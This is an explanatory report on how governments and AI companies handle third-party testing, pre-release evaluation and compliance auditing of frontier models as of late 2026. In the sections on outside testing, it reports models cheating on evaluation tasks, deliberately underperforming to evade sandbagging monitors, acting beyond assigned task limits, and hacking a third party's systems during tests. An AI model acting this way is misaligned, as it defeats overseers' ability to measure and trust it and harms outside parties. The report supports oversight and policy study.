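# How AI companies respond to mandatory third-party testing and reporting of frontier models

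## What do governments require of frontier AI developers, and what is still voluntary?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments in the United States, Europe and Asia have written rules for the companies that build them, out of concern that such a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Most of these rules require a company to assess its own model and publish or file the results. Very few require it to give outsiders access, and much of today's outside testing happens under voluntary agreements.

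### Which models and companies the rules cover

The American state laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (also known as SB 315) contain the same definition almost word for word.

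A common rule of thumb makes the number easier to picture:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only those count. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Later work on the model counts too, so a developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, even though neither step crosses the threshold alone.

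The laws count FLOPs as a total number of operations, so a slow computer running for a year and a fast one running for a month can reach the same figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

A frontier developer is any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, whatever its revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory controlled by a very large company counts as large. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers.

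Compute is a practical measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, but it is a crude proxy for danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation, and they required the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The first version of New York's law also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The final version does not, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not covered, however capable it is.

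The European Union sets a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is classified by default as a model "with systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A company may therefore have obligations under EU law for a model that no American state law covers.

The laws also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. All three state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the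 control of its developer or user. The EU's list also includes harmful manipulation of large populations, which is not in any of the state laws.

### Testing, auditing and self-reporting

People often use "third-party testing" to mean quite different things, which car safety can illustrate. A crash-test laboratory drives a new car into a wall. An inspector visits the factory to check whether staff followed the safety procedures the company had promised to follow. The manufacturer itself prints safety figures in a brochure and notifies the authorities of a faulty brake. A car can do badly in the crash test even if its factory passed the inspection.

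In an external model evaluation, people from outside the company probe the model, for instance by trying to get it to explain how to make a pathogen or by looking for ways around its safeguards. When a public body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute does this, it is government testing. In a compliance audit, an independent firm checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own published safety framework require. Self-reporting under the state laws includes the frontier AI framework (a large developer's account of how it manages catastrophic risk), a transparency report with each new model, and notices of critical safety incidents, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

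Confusing model evaluations with compliance audits leads to mistakes about the law. CSIS lists Illinois as a state that legally requires "third-party model evaluations", in which experts test a model's performance and vulnerabilities. The Illinois law requires an annual "independent audit of compliance", which an auditor could complete without testing the model, and does not require third-party evaluations.

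California and New York do not require third-party evaluations or audits. A large developer there must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it may lawfully report that none did. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate", which seems right.

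### From promises to statutes

The first American arrangement was voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023, including internal and external security testing of their systems before release.

That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a legal duty to report. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of their safety tests. The order left the companies to arrange the tests themselves. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the state legislatures kept the 10^26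 threshold.

California had meanwhile tried a much stricter approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and more outside assessment.

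Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the shutdown duty or the ban. In *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a mid-2025 draft that would have required yearly audits of developers against their own safety protocols from 2030, leaving time for a young auditing industry to grow. By September, the legislature had removed the audit requirement in response to opposition, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It had also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

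*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Far more of the statute deals with the companies' part than with verification. State officials receive incident reports, confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and information from whistleblowers. A company that makes materially false statements risks a penalty, but the statute gives no one in the state government a right to test its models.

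Much the same happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which required a yearly compliance audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers would rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped both the audit and the ban, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois was the exception. Its legislators kept the audit in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

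In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act sets out duties and a voluntary rulebook, the Code of Practice, supplies the detail. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission of them and to assess and mitigate their systemic risks. The Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which supervises these providers, has been able to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, 2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The proposed Digital Omnibus would postpone parts of the Act that cover AI systems in high-risk uses, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU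 AI Office Actually Have?* confirms that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials test the model as part of the process. Because the requirement depends on the kind of service rather than training compute, it covers far more companies than the American laws do. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American laws. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks and submit the results to the science ministry, which has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

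The US federal government came close to requiring tests in spring 2026 but did not. According to CSIS, the White House began considering pre-release review after Anthropic's restricted launch in April of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. June's executive order set up a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the government access to models before deployment. CAISI made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

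The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### The position in December 2026

Secondary accounts of these rules disagree, and the statutes settle most of the disputes. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before New York's amendment, lists an audit among the RAISE Act's duties and gives 1 July 2027 as its start. The amended text contains no audit and takes effect on 1 January 2027. For Illinois, many summaries give a single start date of 1 January 2027, but under the enrolled text large developers need neither a framework nor an auditor until 2028. (Even the signing date varies.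 Latham & Watkins has 7 July, while Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported the ceremony on 6 July.)

| Rule | Does it bind? | Must an outsider be involved? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act: yes. Code: voluntary | Act: only if the AI Office requests access to a model. Code: yes, outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
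| California SB 53 | Yes | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| China's filing system | Yes | Yes, officials test before release | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No | 22 January 2026 |
| US pre-release testing framework | No | Government testers, if the company takes part | June 2026 |
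| White House accord | No | Companies have agreed to hire auditors | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

Outside China, the Illinois law is the only binding rule in the table that routinely requires a third party's involvement. Its audit is more than a year away, and the auditor's job is to check compliance. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but the Commission says it will start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers if those are not enough. Under all of these rules except China's, a company can lawfully release a frontier model that nobody outside the company has tested.

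The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further than any of the binding rules outside China. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than an earlier one already judged acceptable, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, so how much outside testing the Code produces will depend a good deal on how often they use these exceptions.

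## What happens when outsiders test a model before release?

In June 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported on its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the terms of the test along with the results, so the test is a good example of the process from contract to publication.

### One test from start to finish

METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, and the findings are awkward enough for OpenAI that it can't have used its veto very heavily. Still, outsiders can't compare the approved report with the one METR would have written without the approval clause.

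OpenAI then gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR used both through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so the models stayed with OpenAI. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding tool, Codex, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

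The version without guardrails matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. A tester who sees only refusals learns about the guardrails, which someone may later get around, but very little about what the model can do. The raw reasoning matters because it can show whether the model worked out an answer honestly or noticed that it was being tested.

METR then ran its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

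Sol sometimes cheated on the test, so its result depended on how METR scored those attempts. The horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though METR doesn't consider the test reliable at that length, as the technology news site eWeek (2026) explained. If a law or a company's safety framework required extra precautions above 100 hours, whether Sol needed them would depend on how cheating was scored, which few lawmakers would think to specify.

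METR published its report on 26 June, about two weeks before the model's public release on 9 July. In other cases the gap was shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reconstructs the 2025 schedule for GPT-5: METR received a first checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on 10 July and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or postpone the launch.

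### How much access, and for how long

Outside testers' access ranges from the public interface to versions with reduced safeguards and visible reasoning, and then to internal documents. The deepest access lets them examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. Testers in the Sol test had access to a version with reduced safeguards, the model's reasoning and some internal information.

Companies have shown that they can go further. For a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the aim as assessing the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The pilot covered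 several companies at once and wasn't holding up a product launch, which probably made it easier for them to share this much.

Time is often the tighter limit. The table compares the durations that miclchen collected from evaluators and system cards (documents that companies publish about a model and its tests) with two official periods.

| Test or rule | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks |
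| METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days |
| EU Code of Practice, example of an appropriate period | At least 20 business days |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |

All three tests were shorter than the four working weeks in the Code. Three tests of one company's models don't establish a trend, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, had a narrower job than METR. But eight days leaves little time to design a new test, run it, find the bugs and run it again.

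Outside testing can give a fuller picture of a model than a company's own benchmark scores would be likely to. When METR examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it used an unpublished machine-learning problem, so the model could not have memorised the solution. According to *METR*, an online summary of Anthropic's account, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. It also found that the model judged ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and was overconfident in its conclusions.

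Outsiders may test a different model from the one the public gets. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later found a substantial gap between the abilities of the early Mythos Preview it had first examined and those of the final version. Safeguards can also change late. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own external red-teaming campaigns, in which people try to break a model's defences, had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. That's a little harsh, since OpenAI had used outside red-teamers, but a check by testers the company chose is weaker evidence than a retest by the original tester.

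More time with the final version would solve that problem, but not the problem of models that behave differently under test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produced shorter and more compressed reasoning than Sol, which gives testers less to read. According to the summary in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being caught by monitors built to detect this. AISI's testing was still useful. It found that in a minority of cases Astra took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software supply chains, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

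### What the industry thinks outside tests are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three functions of outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). It calls them confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An outsider might rerun a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer can also check the company's whole argument, from test results to the decision to release, without using the model.

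In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods, such as running METR's task suite or trying to break the model's safeguards with tricks a criminal might use. In supplementation, they provide expertise the company lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design an internal test.

A company could engage outsiders only for confirmation or supplementation and truthfully report third-party involvement, even though none of them had formed an independent view of how dangerous the model was. Most people who hear that a third party tested a model would probably picture a robustness assessment, so it matters a great deal which of these jobs the outsiders did.

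The Forum treats outside testing as a complement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate". It points out that few organisations can do the work securely and well, and that results from different assessors are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards. It also wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. It says that giving assessors a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

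Giving testers a capable model without safeguards carries a security risk, because thieves would want such a model and each additional person with access gives them another way to steal it. But the Sol test shows that a tester can use such a version through an API without holding a copy. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the weights in-house, but a much weaker reason to refuse testers the version without safeguards or enough time to test it.

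### Europe's rule and its two exemptions

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must have outsiders test their models, unless an exemption applies. The European think tank interface, which supported mandatory outside assessment before release despite growing opposition from industry, called it arguably the most contentious measure during the drafting.

The final text of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* reads: "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". "Independent external" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions.

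The Code also calls for more access than the Forum does. Testers should get, as appropriate, the model's chains of thought, its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each next word), its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse testers' inputs or the model's outputs without the testers' express permission. This protection is important because a company could otherwise study the questions and prepare its next model for them.

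The first exemption applies if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model". To use it, a company picks a "safe reference model" and compares the new model with it, one systemic risk at a time. The new model qualifies if:

- the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise,
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and
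- no known difference between the two would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

An exemption from outside testing makes sense when a company has already had its flagship tested and then releases a smaller, cheaper version that does worse on everything, because the company would learn little from a second round. But a new flagship that is clearly better than the old one at hacking, for example, should still be tested, at least for the risk of cyberattacks.

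The weak point is that the company does the comparison itself. It may disregard minor gains in ability if it concludes that they don't materially increase the risk, and quick benchmarks can miss a new skill that a patient tester would find. The reference model also doesn't have to have been tested by outsiders. A company can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company with a strong older model could therefore compare several later ones with it and never hire an evaluator. The Code does require a safety margin for uncertainty, and a company whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

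The second exemption covers companies that "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days can be enough to qualify. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty, but it does not have to delay the release.

A company could also use this exemption to avoid the duty. It decides which evaluators are qualified, and the Code sets no minimum fee that it must offer them. If its call for evaluators offered little money and demanded elaborate security, nobody might apply, and the company could then go ahead with only its own tests. The shortage of evaluators that the Forum describes would make it plausible that the company had found no one qualified.

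The claim that no suitable outside tester exists is less plausible from the largest developers than from small ones. METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and AISI have all tested OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would struggle to make that claim, at least for the risks these groups study. A small company competing for the same few testers might genuinely be unable to find one. Under the Code, such companies may be able to get support from the AI Office.

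### Testing for the US government

The US government has no comparable rulebook for testing. Its main civilian tester, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from across government take part. A government tester may therefore know things about weapons that neither the company nor a nonprofit such as METR is allowed to know.

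The announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results, so it doesn't show how often CAISI found a serious problem or whether any company changed a model in response.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same office tests the companies and defends their interests abroad.

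The centre's agreements are voluntary, and companies can withdraw at any time. It can't compel a company to submit a model or delay a release. The centre has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a separate process, which deals only with hacking ability. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

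1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

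Under the order, the 30 days in step 3 come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may be some time before public release. News reports often describe this step as a 30-day review before public release. The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or approval requirement. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so the process would not cover a model that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking, though CAISI might still test that model under its own agreement.

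The May draft of the order was tougher. It would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

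Officials presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It is unclear exactly what they agreed to. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, while Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies present had accepted the arrangement.

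The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and smaller laboratories that were not at the meeting have complained. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). There is a case for hiding the benchmark itself, since developers could train for it and it might reveal what the NSA knows about attacks. It's harder to see why the public can't know which models are eligible or who the trusted partners are, because without that information outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a review.

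### Why companies agree, and what they resist

In practice, the government has more power than the order suggests. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again. Forlini reports that it also worked closely with OpenAI before the debut of GPT-5.6. None of this required a testing law. A company that has seen a rival temporarily lose its newest products has a strong reason to show officials a model early, even if doing so is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), likewise described the order as voluntary in form but backed by "significant institutional architecture".

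Another benefit to companies is that government testers can check for dangers the companies lack the clearance to study. The Next Web also argues that companies use voluntary testing to hold off legislation, since several draft bills would give CAISI permanent authority and make evaluation mandatory. It concedes that the threat of legislation is less convincing under an administration that says it prefers light regulation.

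Companies are fairly consistent in what they resist. They have objected to mandatory outside assessment in Europe and to a long government review in Washington. Their industry body wants to keep access to a minimum, and OpenAI retained approval over METR's report. Several companies have let outsiders test their most capable models, so they don't seem to fear the tests themselves very much. They want to keep deciding when testing happens, how deep it goes and what is made public afterwards.

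Voluntary access is also easy to take away, even from AISI, one of the most experienced testers in the world. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, explaining that these were American companies. The request had no legal force, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

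### When testing does harm

Testing can be dangerous, and in 2026 some tests harmed systems outside the companies that built the models. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. Forlini reported that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its models.

These incidents complicate the case for deeper access. The most informative tests of hacking ability use a model with few safeguards and realistic tools, but a mistake under those conditions can hurt someone who never agreed to take part.

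The published terms of testing do little about this. The June order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders and protection of intellectual property when the government has access to a model, but these measures mainly protect the developer and its model. The Code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security. It also requires companies to put models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out. Neither document specifically requires testers to isolate hacking tests from other people's systems or sets out who pays if a test reaches those systems.

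Both texts predate the incidents. The White House completed its framework afterwards and may have added such rules, but the public can't check while the framework is secret. In one modest visible change, OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card on 9 September to clarify how one of its alignment tests related to the Hugging Face incident and to add detail on the limitations of that work.

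## What does a mandatory compliance audit involve?

An auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 will rely mostly on a company's documents, unlike outside testers such as METR. SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Nobody has carried out an audit under it yet, so the statute's text is the best guide to what one will involve.

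### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

Only large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies if it qualifies later. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts on 1 April.

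But the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for the auditor's report, so a developer that hired its first auditor late in 2028 might have nothing to publish until well into 2029.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act. Under that section a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, issue transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about how well it follows its framework. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company told the state about an incident on time. (Oddly, a federal law can stand in for the Illinois one only if it requires audits that appear to cover incident reporting too.)

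The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that subcontracts to safety researchers could therefore qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't provide for state approval of auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

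The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. For security, the developer may limit note-taking, forbid copying, demand confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10,
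- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations,
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them real power,
- the names of the audit staff, any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them,
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and
- the lead auditor's signature.

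The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material", so much will depend on the auditor's judgement. The assessment of internal controls is probably the most demanding part of the audit. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers prepare for it by appointing a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and writing down how staff should escalate a serious incident.

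Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

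A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad report could give the attorney general evidence of a violation, but it isn't a violation in itself.

### A precise promise and a vague one

The auditor checks a company largely against promises the company wrote itself, so the wording of those promises matters a great deal. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Other companies' wording is much looser. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes one example without naming the company: "we may also solicit external expert input".

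Suppose a developer's framework contains that sentence and also a promise to publish a risk report at least every six months. The developer publishes reports on 12 January 2028, 3 July 2028 and 21 January 2029. The auditor can see from the dates on the developer's website that the third report came 18 days late.

The auditor would then ask why the report was late. Suppose internal emails show that the safety team finished it in December, but an executive held it back until after a product launch. The eighteen-day delay may not be a material deviation, but the reason for it is more worrying. It suggests that the person in charge of safety reporting couldn't publish without permission from someone with a commercial interest in waiting. The auditor could describe this under internal controls and recommend that the company change who signs off on reports.

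To check the promise about experts, the auditor would ask for contracts, meeting notes and correspondence. But the company said only that it "may" consult experts, so it would have kept its word whether or not it consulted any.

| Promise | What the records show | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A risk report at least every six months | Every report on time | The company complied |
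| A risk report at least every six months | One report 18 days late | The company deviated; whether materially is a judgement |
| "May also solicit external expert input" | Twenty experts consulted | The company complied |
| "May also solicit external expert input" | No experts consulted | The company complied |

The auditor reaches the same conclusion in the last two rows even though the facts are opposite, so a reader of the published summary could not tell whether experts were involved. The auditor can also check the company's transparency reports. If the company claimed in one that outside experts had reviewed a model, the missing records would be a serious problem.

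Plenty of real wording falls between these two examples. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes exercises with internal "and (where appropriate) external experts". An auditor could ask who decides when external experts are appropriate and whether they recorded their reasons, but would struggle to say that a decision was wrong.

A promise can also be easy to check without being binding. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that, according to GovAI, are explicitly not hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. An auditor could easily confirm both, but missing them wouldn't have broken Anthropic's policy.

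All this gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a company that promises a report every six months can be fined for a late one, while a vague promise avoids that risk. A developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies explain their changes. SB 315 helps a little by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

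### Passing the audit without being safe

Even a precise framework may be a bad one. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through every step of making a dangerous pathogen. If its new model can guide a novice through all but one step, the company could release it and the auditor would correctly report that the company complied.

The frameworks that auditors would check seem thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on four aspects of risk management, and the median score ranged from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for treating them. Those scores depend on the study's own criteria, and some companies have revised their frameworks since. A company could meet every commitment in a framework like that and still leave a lot of risk unmanaged.

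The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that the Illinois audit is "relatively modest", and treats this partly as a strength. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, so an auditor with the power to decide would be enforcing a contested standard. It is much easier to check whether a company did what it said it would. That check is worth making because strict release rules would offer little protection if executives could waive them whenever a launch was due, and outsiders currently have no reliable way of finding out. The centre would like other states to go further and set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

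### A more ambitious kind of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" much more broadly than Illinois does, to cover both model evaluations and compliance audits. The auditors they propose would check a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, with deep access to confidential information. Some of the authors work at organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would presumably get more work if governments adopted the plan.

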